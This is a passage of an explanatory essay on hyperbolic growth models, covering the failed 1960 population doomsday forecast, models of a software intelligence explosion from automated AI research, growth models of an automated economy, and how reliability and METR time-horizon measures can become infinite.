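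He takes the infinity as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable and that output "might someday spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI.

He also quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret such singularities as signs of a "fundamental and abrupt change of regime", like water turning to steam. The population record fits this poorly, because the change of regime began around 1968, almost sixty years before the blow-up date, and was gradual. Growth took about half a century to halve, without a spike or plunge. An infinity in a fitted curve means that the curve must fail somewhere, but it doesn't show when, or that the failure will be dramatic.

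### What the failed date means for other hyperbolic models

The failure of the 1960 forecast is strong evidence against the argument that a hyperbola must be a good guide to the future because it has long fitted the past. Nothing in the two thousand years of data used by von Foerster and colleagues indicated that population growth would begin to slow within a decade.

The end of the acceleration counts much less against the idea that past growth was hyperbolic, or against Kremer's explanation of it. If extra output once led to more children and now doesn't, the same mechanism accounts for both the acceleration and its end. This also doesn't mean that every other feedback loop will break. Research on AI software, for instance, does not depend on how many children people want.

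The Earth's finite room rules out an infinite population, but it had little to do with why growth actually slowed. Under the formula, the population would have reached one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before becoming infinite. Real population growth began to slow with under 4 billion people, when there was still plenty of room. A forecast that followed the curve until people ran out of standing room would have been almost as wrong as one that followed it to infinity.

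*Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a ceiling by multiplying the growth equation by a term that falls to zero as the population approaches a maximum. This removes the infinity and can match the recent data, but several different settings seem to work, so it is hard to tell from the data where the population will level off.

The population case suggests watching the growth rate as well as the total. On Roodman's simple curve, world output should have been growing by about 6% a year in 2019. It had doubled since 2000, an average of less than 4% a year. He notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that this one could be permanent or a century-long pause.

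## The feedback loop in AI research

In AI research, better software supplies more artificial researchers, who can improve the software further. Whether this loop is strong enough to reach infinity depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how much extra researchers help. Only rough estimates of both exist.

### The idea production function

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

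dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how fast and how well they work.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results, λ is below 1.

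The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is E^λ/A^β. If β is 1, the growth rate a fixed team can achieve halves every time A doubles. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

The team therefore has to grow to keep A growing at a steady percentage rate, and the amount depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Each doubling of A requires about 41% more researchers if r is 2, twice as many if r is 1, and four times as many if r is a half.

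As long as people do the research, none of this leads to infinity. The research workforce grows at a rate set by hiring budgets and universities, and the growth rate of A settles at r times that rate. If research labour doubled every year and r were 1.5, software quality would grow 2.8-fold a year, which is fast but still exponential.

### When AI supplies all the researchers

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If A measures how efficiently AI runs, the number of artificial researchers on the same chips is proportional to it, so E = kA. Substituting this into the equation gives

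dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c is k^λ. This is the standard equation with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β, which can also be written 1 + β(r − 1). Software quality becomes infinite on a finite date if r is above 1.

Each doubling of A now brings a doubling of the workforce. If r is above 1, less than a doubling is enough to keep up the pace, so the next doubling comes faster. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

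The step from E to kA assumes full automation, which AI companies have not reached. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision.

### Measuring r

When research labour and software quality both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research labour. Both are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, used the number of published papers in three fields of AI as a stand-in for research labour and compared it with estimates of how fast software in each field had become more efficient. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, had earlier surveyed the methods for such estimates and warned that the results can be highly uncertain. Tadepalli (2026)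 includes their figure for computer chess in a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range (90%; 95% for chess) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
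| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli lists the paper's range for r as 1 to 4.

For language models, Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, rather than the number of papers. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96, half the estimate from papers. The estimate can fall above or below 1 depending on what counts as research effort.

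Several problems could make the true r lower than these estimates. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. If such gains are attributed to research alone, the resulting estimate of r would be too high for a period in which computing power stays fixed.

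Other problems may make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, better tools for using the model, and ideas from outside the field. For example, language models use "residual connections", a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but Ho and Whitfill's count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it. Ho and Whitfill think research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, including academic work would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

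### Tenfold in seventeen months, infinite in nineteen

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Both r and p are then about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements now take to halve the computing needed to train a system of a given ability. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the times:

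4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues end their calculation there, but the equation has no stopping point. The whole series adds up to 4.5/(1 − 2^−0.39), or 19.0 months, so the same numbers that give a tenfold pace after 17 months give infinite software quality less than two months later.

| Doublings so far | Software quality, start = 1 | Pace, start = 1 | Months from start | Time left until infinity |
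|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 19 months |
| 3 | 8 | 2.3 | 10.6 | 8.4 months |
| 6 | 64 | 5.1 | 15.2 | 3.8 months |
| 9 | 512 | 11 | 17.3 | 7 weeks |
| 20 | about 1 million | 220 | 18.9 | 2.6 days |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 3,300 | 19.0 | 4 hours |

For any r above 1, the pace is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up date, so when the pace has risen tenfold, a tenth of the original time is left. Predicting a tenfold acceleration with this equation therefore assumes that it holds for nine-tenths of the time to the blow-up. But even if the equation stopped holding nearly four months before that date, the pace would already have risen fivefold.

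The date also depends on λ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that λ cannot exceed 1, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Tadepalli also assumes this limit. Keeping r at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 moves the infinity from 19 months to almost 26.

The starting pace is a bigger problem. The 17-month calculation begins at today's rate of progress, as though full automation added no researchers on the first day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, while frontier AI companies employ thousands. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in E would immediately raise the pace in the equation about 16,000-fold, and software quality would become infinite in under an hour.

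Nobody believes this, and Ho and Whitfill criticise the model for a similarly absurd result. The model has no limit on how much research can go on in parallel. Economists developed its equation for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year.

### Random improvements

Real research does not advance along a smooth curve. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the curve with separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies A by the same factor, and as A rises, ideas arrive more often on average. The paper takes its values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues.

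Randomness changes the date of the blow-up but does not prevent it. A is certain to become infinite in finite time if r is above 1, and never does if r is 1 or less. The shocks in Roodman's model of world output can be negative, but every idea here is an improvement, so bad luck can only delay the blow-up.

How uncertain the date is depends on the size of the ideas.

| Each idea multiplies A by | Average months to infinity | 90% range, months | Chance of infinity within a year |
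|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | about 1 in 9 trillion |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

When progress comes from many small ideas, short and long waits between them cancel out. If it depends instead on a few large ideas, most of the time is spent waiting for the first few, so a slow start can delay everything by years.

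For very small ideas, the average approaches 16.65 months instead of 19 because Li and colleagues fix the starting growth rate, not the length of the first doubling. A would double in 4.5 months if it kept growing at that starting rate, but the rate rises, so the first doubling on the smooth curve takes only 3.9 months.

The date of the infinity stays equally hard to predict, in relative terms, as it gets closer. If each idea doubles A, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. This is true even if the forecaster knows the model and all its settings exactly.

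Li and colleagues also asked how soon an ideal observer could tell acceleration from steady growth. The observer sees every idea arrive, knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be, and accepts a 5% risk of error. If each idea improves A by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves about ten months. If each idea doubles A, the observer needs nine ideas, which takes an average of 17.3 months. By then the pace is more than ten times what it was, and under two months remain.

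Uncertainty about r matters more than luck in the long run. Li and colleagues tried a distribution of r values that matches the computer vision range in the first table. About 74% of the values are above 1. Of those, half give a smooth-curve blow-up date within 17.3 months, but 15% give one more than five years away and 7% more than ten. Each of these cases reaches infinity on a finite date, but the average waiting time is infinite because the date can be arbitrarily far away when r is barely above 1.

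They call all these numbers illustrations, not forecasts. Nothing in the data directly corresponds to the size of an idea, and a lab's output does not arrive in equal steps. They also show that a fixed delay before using each improvement would prevent the infinity.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

The A in the 19-month calculation measures how little computing it takes to train a system of a given ability. Infinite A would mean that training such a system took no computing. With a higher A, a lab could train a more capable system on the same chips, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in ability is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion and call this assumption "potentially questionable".

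The estimates of r also come from training efficiency, but the number of artificial researchers a lab can run depends on inference efficiency, which is how little computing a trained system needs to run. The two may improve at different rates.

Having more researchers may also not make up for a lack of ability. Ho and Whitfill say that infinite copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that, in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

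Tadepalli therefore divides progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing produces on those tasks. Doing a task better therefore counts as a gain in efficiency. The tasks depend on one another, so extra work on some cannot fully make up for too little work on others.

His model has one r for efficiency and another for capability. The first is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second is how many times the maximum amount of research doubles for the same increase in effort, where the maximum is what could get done if computing were unlimited and only the tasks left to humans held it back. A becomes infinite on a finite date only if both are above 1, and in the long run the smaller one replaces r in the formula for p.

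If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves fast enough, AI takes over more and more tasks, but the lab has to spread the same chips across all of them. In Tadepalli's model, A can become infinite even though people keep some share of the tasks at every level of A, as long as that share shrinks fast enough.

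He estimates the efficiency version by pooling four measurements of how fast algorithms have improved, which gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, and comparing the two rates gives an estimate of 1.07.

For capability, he uses the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software and research task it can complete with a 50% success rate. For the best systems, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend due to growing computing power, he gets 3.45.

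Both estimates are above 1, but their 95% ranges extend below it, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of possible values, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span weak and conflicting evidence. One of his four efficiency measurements implies growth of about 9% a year, while another implies that efficiency more than triples each year.

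A more robust finding is that efficiency was the smaller of the two in 80% of the draws. If 1.07 is about right, the infinity also comes much later. With β still at 1.01 and efficiency initially growing at Tadepalli's central rate, the standard formula gives a blow-up date about 15 years away instead of 19 months.

His model leaves out one thing that AI researchers need a great deal of, which is computing power for experiments.

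### Can more researchers make up for too few experiments?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several shortages that could weaken the loop, including human labour and computing power for experiments, for training and for running artificial researchers. It is disputed whether more thinking can replace more experiments. A larger workforce might design each experiment better and choose more carefully which to run, or it might soon have far more ideas than it can test.

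Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, they can do so only up to a point. Whitfill and Wu worked out when software quality would become infinite with a fixed stock of computing:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research effort feeds the loop, so r times that share must be above 1.
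- If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as A rises. Human researchers alone could then set off the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Even in the middle case, software quality never becomes infinite. Ho and Whitfill put computing's share of the effort at about two-thirds, so they divide all their estimates of r by three, which brings all the central values below 1. With λ and β from the 19-month calculation, the growth exponent p drops from 1.39 to about 0.46, and software quality grows a little more slowly than the square of time.

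To measure σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the labs used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this pattern gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and computing can easily replace each other.

But experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, counting how many experiments near the size of the largest models a lab could afford. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

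Neither result is strong evidence. Both come from the same 27 observations, one for each lab in each year with data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate more than the first, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of experiments near the frontier never changed.

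The disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, better software reduces the compute needed for both experiments and AI researchers. Doubling A would then double the number of each, and the condition would again be that r is above 1, even if neither can replace the other. If experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, the number of experiments would not double in this way, because better software would also make the next large model more demanding to imitate. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

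A shortage of experiments could rule out infinity and still allow a large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. If the whole speedup arrived at once, with computing fixed and β at 1.01, the pace would return to today's after about six months because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Software quality would rise almost thirtyfold in those six months, which would take about 22 months at the current rate.

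## Infinite output in models of an automated economy

An economy has a longer feedback loop than an AI laboratory. It invests part of its output in machines and research, which raise output further. In ordinary growth models, this loop is too weak to cause explosive growth, because machines need workers and investment cannot produce more workers. Full automation would remove that limit, and in many models output then becomes infinite in finite time.

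### What changes when machines do all the work

If a bakery buys a second set of ovens but hires nobody to run them, it bakes more bread, but not twice as much. The same is true of a whole economy. When capital (machines, buildings and equipment) earns a third of all income, the standard model implies that doubling it raises output by only about 26%. Wear and tear doubles too, so eventually all investment goes into replacing what wears out. From then on, output per person grows only as fast as technology improves.

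If machines can do every task, investment can add labor as well as equipment. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, which doubles the amount the economy can invest. If technology stays the same, the economy grows exponentially. If technology also improves, each machine produces more, so the economy can build new machines faster and the growth rate rises. Robots and AI systems would restore the link between higher output and more workers that the demographic transition broke.

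In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They observe that people who give a date for the singularity disagree about which kind they are predicting. They think Kurzweil expects Type I and Vinge Type II, although Vinge said in 2005 that nothing need become infinite at his singularity.

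A Type I explosion occurs if machines do all the work of making goods while technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year, new machines initially add 10% a year to the capital stock, and 5% of the stock wears out each year. Output then grows by 7% a year. After 35 years, technology has doubled, so new machines add 20% a year and output grows by 17%. After 70 years, output grows by 37% a year. This growth is double exponential, like the solution of dA/dt = A log A, so output stays finite at every date.

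For a Type II explosion, technology has to respond to the number of machines. Suppose machines do all the research as well, and output rises in proportion to technology. If the economy invests a fixed share of its output and wear and tear is small enough to ignore, the capital stock K eventually follows the standard equation, dK/dt = kK^p, with

p = 1 + 1/(1 + β)

Here β is again the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take a β of 3 from earlier research on economic growth, much higher than the 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use for AI software. With β at 3, p is 1.25. If the capital stock is growing at 10% a year by then, it becomes infinite 40 years later, or 20 years later if β is 1.

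If ideas get harder to find, the infinity in this model comes later, but it still comes, because p is above 1 for any finite β. Even if research becomes very slow, the number of machines keeps growing exponentially, which makes up for the difficulty of finding ideas. In the software loop, by contrast, a high enough β prevents a blow-up, because the number of artificial researchers grows only when the software improves.

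### When machines do only part of the work

Aghion and colleagues show that output can become infinite even if people keep some of the tasks for ever. Their model has one equation for output and one for technology:

Y = A^η K^m L^(1−m)

dA/dt = cK^n A^(1−β)

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is the number of workers, which stays constant. The economy invests a fixed share of Y in new capital. The number of human researchers also stays constant and is part of c. β is the same as before, and the other letters have these meanings:

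- η (eta) is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%.
- m is the share of the tasks in making goods that machines do.
- n is the share of the tasks in research that machines do.

To see when the loop explodes, follow a 1% improvement in technology round it. The improvement raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. In the end the capital stock rises by η/(1 − m) per cent. Each extra 1% of capital then improves technology by n/β per cent. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the original improvement by

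γ = η/(1 − m) × n/β

Output becomes infinite in a finite time if γ (gamma) is above 1. If γ is 1, growth is eventually exponential. If γ is below 1, each pass through the loop adds less than the last, and growth slows. Wear and tear does not change the condition, because new investment far exceeds it as output approaches infinity.

Phil Trammell, an economist who works on growth and AI, found a mistake in the last step of the condition's published proof and supplied a correct one. Jones (2026) then published a shorter proof, written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. This proof replaces capital and technology with powers of themselves, chosen so that the growth of each depends only on the other. Multiplying the two remaining exponents gives γ.

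The amount of automation needed for infinite output depends mostly on β. If η is 1 and machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, that share has to exceed a third when β is 0.5, a half when β is 1, and three-quarters when β is 3. In this model, the share of production tasks that machines do equals capital's share of income, which Jones and Tonetti put at 42% for American private business in 2023. If β were 0.5 and research were as automated as production, the United States would therefore already be on a path to infinite output. Its growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

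If machines do all the research but people still make all the goods, γ is 1/β when η is 1, and output becomes infinite only if β is below 1. Aghion and colleagues doubt that β is that low. They distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. People have to learn ever more before they can contribute anything new, which might not hold back an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge. But researchers may also have already made the easiest discoveries, and a more capable AI system would not add to the number of easy discoveries left.

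They also describe how an approaching infinity could remove the incentive to bring it about. Suppose each innovation needs a step that machines can do, followed by one that only people can do. A company pays for the human step because it expects to profit until somebody makes its invention obsolete. If machines make the next innovation possible almost immediately, the company has no time to earn that profit. Companies then stop paying for human research, and growth tapers off.

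### Several loops feeding one another

The model above has a single technology for the whole economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) instead give each sector its own technology, which can help research in other sectors. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips allow more software research.

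Feedback loops can explode when linked, even if none of them would alone. Suppose a 10% improvement in software leads to a further 7% improvement, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Alone, this loop fades, as the 7% leads to 4.9%, then 3.4%. Suppose chips behave the same way, and a 10% improvement in either also brings a 4% improvement in the other. If both start with a 10% improvement, each then gains 7% from itself and 4% from the other, for a total of 11%. The next round brings 12.1%, and the rounds keep growing.

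Davidson and colleagues add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so a sector whose own r is below 1 can still be part of an explosion.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. That timeline depends on recent AI trends continuing and on complete automation of software research. The 5% figure matters more, because most sceptical arguments point to work outside software that AI cannot yet do, and in this simulation people still do almost all of that work. They also report that bottlenecks do not change the result if machines take over tasks fast enough.

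### Infinite intelligence with finite output

Aghion and colleagues consider what would happen if AI improved itself until its intelligence became infinite. They divide the economy's tasks into cognitive and physical ones. If physical tasks, such as laying bricks, are essential, infinite intelligence may not raise output much, because people or machines still have to do those tasks. Output becomes infinite only if the AI can also improve physical work without limit. They give an equation in which it can, but note that the physical world might limit this improvement.

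How much a slow task holds back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of spending initially goes on tasks that AI will improve, the formula is simple:

1/Y = 0.9/X + 0.1/Z

X is how much gets done of the tasks that improve, and Z is how much gets done of the rest. X, Z and output all start at 1. If Z stays at 1, output rises to 5.3 when X is 10, 9.2 when X is 100, and 9.9 when X is 1,000. If X becomes infinite, the first term disappears and output is 10. Similarly, if nine hours of a ten-hour job become instantaneous, the job still takes an hour.

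Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If productivity becomes infinite in tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of costs (roughly software's share) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| A third of costs (a guess at cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 38 |
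| 90% of costs | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 99% of costs | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million | 10^18 |

If σ is 1, every number in the table is infinite. Infinite productivity in software alone, which makes up 2% of the economy, would then make output infinite.

The calculation leaves each remaining task with the workers and machines it had before, so it underestimates long-run output. Suppose people did all the tasks at first, and everyone who lost work to AI moved into the remaining 10% and was just as productive there. Ten times as many people would then do those tasks, and with σ at 0.5 output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold, but it would still be finite. Retraining that many people would take time, though, and some tasks are limited more by scarce materials than by a lack of workers.

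Machines could also take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so that people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks but never run out. Aghion and colleagues show that this can produce steady exponential growth, at a higher rate than before. So AI could automate more of the economy every year forever without causing either type of explosion.

### Does the infinity rest on a knife edge?

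Some critics object that models like these predict infinite output only under knife-edge assumptions, where a small change in a single number would keep output finite.

The objection is mistaken about γ, because output becomes infinite for every value above 1. Steady exponential growth, by contrast, requires one exact value when the number of workers is constant. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue more generally that an AI workforce that expands with investment brings back increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. This does not depend on a finely tuned formula. They find explosive growth plausible, but do not think the evidence justifies high confidence.

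The objection is stronger for σ, because the model in which partial automation leads to infinite output depends on σ being exactly 1. If σ is even slightly below 1, output cannot become infinite while any task depends on people who improve slowly. If σ is above 1, machines can replace workers so easily that investment alone can make output infinite, without further automation.

As the table shows, lowering σ from 1 to 0.9 rules out infinite output, but infinite productivity in 90% of the economy still multiplies output a billionfold. At a σ of 0.3, it multiplies output less than threefold. Predicting whether automation would transform the economy therefore requires a rough estimate of σ, but whether σ is exactly 1 hardly matters.

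### What income shares reveal

The economist William Nordhaus suggested looking for signs of a coming singularity in economic data. If information technology can easily replace other inputs, its share of spending should rise as it gets cheaper, because businesses will buy so much more of it. If machines are replacing workers throughout the economy, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he applied tests like these and concluded that the singularity was not near.

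More recent data show a similar pattern for computers. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Over the same period, computing became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. This is what happens when σ is below 1, because businesses use more computing as it gets cheaper, but not enough more to keep its share of income from falling. Similarly, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

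Capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% by 2023. This is the direction Nordhaus's test would require, though the share is still far from 100%.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in their main calculations, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which typically give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies allow machines to take over new tasks, so Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between a fixed set of tasks must be lower still. But the studies measured responses to fairly small changes in wages and prices, so applying their results to an economy in which most tasks cost nothing is a long extrapolation.

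The falling computer share is also weak evidence of how many tasks AI will take over. Computers have mostly become better at things they could already do, while AI systems are learning to do things that only people could do. According to Jones and Tonetti, machines taking on new tasks has mattered more in the past than machines improving at old ones. They calculate that productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would have been 87% lower if machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks.

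### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. They ran it under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In one, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, in which machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, which widens the gap to 9.5 points.

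| | AI continues past trends | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | above 6% a year by 2030 |
| Income around 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite |

Both results come from a draft whose numbers Jones and Tonetti say may change. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how fast machines had taken over tasks, and they call this estimate a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half as high, the smallest gap between machine and human improvement that fits the data drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

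Jones and Tonetti describe the explosion in the second column as notably slow, since even this extreme case takes until about 2060. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues it takes only six years, although both models include feedback from output to research and allow ideas to get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated from the beginning. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation has to spread through the economy, and growth explodes only when the last tasks that depend on people have been automated.

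Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to bottlenecks of this kind, which economists regard as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) traces the disagreement further back, to different beliefs about how wide a range of tasks AI will be able to learn. A past invention such as the combine harvester took over a few tasks and left the rest to people, so the rest became the bottleneck. An AI system that could learn any task a person can do would leave no tasks to become a bottleneck, so σ would no longer matter.

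In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes if AI continues past trends and machines eventually take over every task. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth first speeds up and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. The two growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

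## When the infinity belongs to the measure and not to the machine

A machine that completes 99% of its tasks fails once in every 100, on average. At 99.9%, it fails once in every 1,000. Engineers use this kind of average, called the mean time between failures, to describe equipment such as pumps and hard drives. If the machine stops failing altogether, the average number of tasks per failure becomes infinite, although nothing about the machine itself does.

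Steady progress is enough to produce the infinity. Suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Failure rate | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 8 | 2% | 50 |
| 9 | 1% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0% | infinite |

The last column follows the standard equation with p = 2, so it is almost the same kind of curve as the 1960 population formula. But the failure rate falls by no more in the tenth month than in the first. In practice, the last few failures are often the hardest to remove. If the failure rate halved every month instead, tasks per failure would double every month and never become infinite. Still, as Ord notes, no law of nature prevents a system from reaching 100% reliability.

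### Which infinities a change of scale removes

Ord compares this case with one from physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole that contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary that nothing inside can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates. Other coordinates remove it, but none remove the infinity at the centre. Physicists call the removable kind a coordinate singularity. Ord calls the other kind essential, though mathematicians use that word differently.

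Longitude is a more familiar example. Someone who walks in a straight line past the North Pole, a metre to one side, crosses almost 180 degrees of longitude in a few steps. If the path goes exactly over the pole, the longitude changes by 180 degrees in an instant, so its rate of change is infinite. This happens because the lines of longitude meet at the pole, and the walker notices nothing unusual.

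Taking the logarithm of a measure does not remove an infinity. The base-10 logarithm of a million tasks per failure is only 6, but both the count and its logarithm grow without limit as the end of the tenth month approaches. Measuring success as a percentage removes the infinity, because a percentage has a finite range and reaches 100 instead.

Taking logarithms can make exponential growth look linear. Elo chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its strength grows by a third every year. Ord points out that researchers who describe progress in computer chess as linear could equally well call it exponential. Switching between the two scales cannot add or remove a blow-up date, because strength becomes infinite exactly when its logarithm does.

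### How a time horizon becomes infinite

METR's time horizon can become infinite in much the same way as the number of tasks per failure. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people on a set of tasks and ran each AI system on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fitted a curve that relates each system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

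The fitted curve amounts to a simple rule for the odds of success:

odds = c/L^b

L is the time a person needs, in hours, c is the odds of success on a one-hour task, and b sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, which is c^(1/b) hours. Suppose a system keeps completing 90% of one-hour tasks, so c stays at 9, while developers gradually lower b to zero.

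| b | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 53% | 9 hours |
| 0.5 | 90% | 76% | 81 hours |
| 0.25 | 90% | 84% | more than 3 working years |
| 0.1 | 90% | 88% | more than a million working years |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | infinite |

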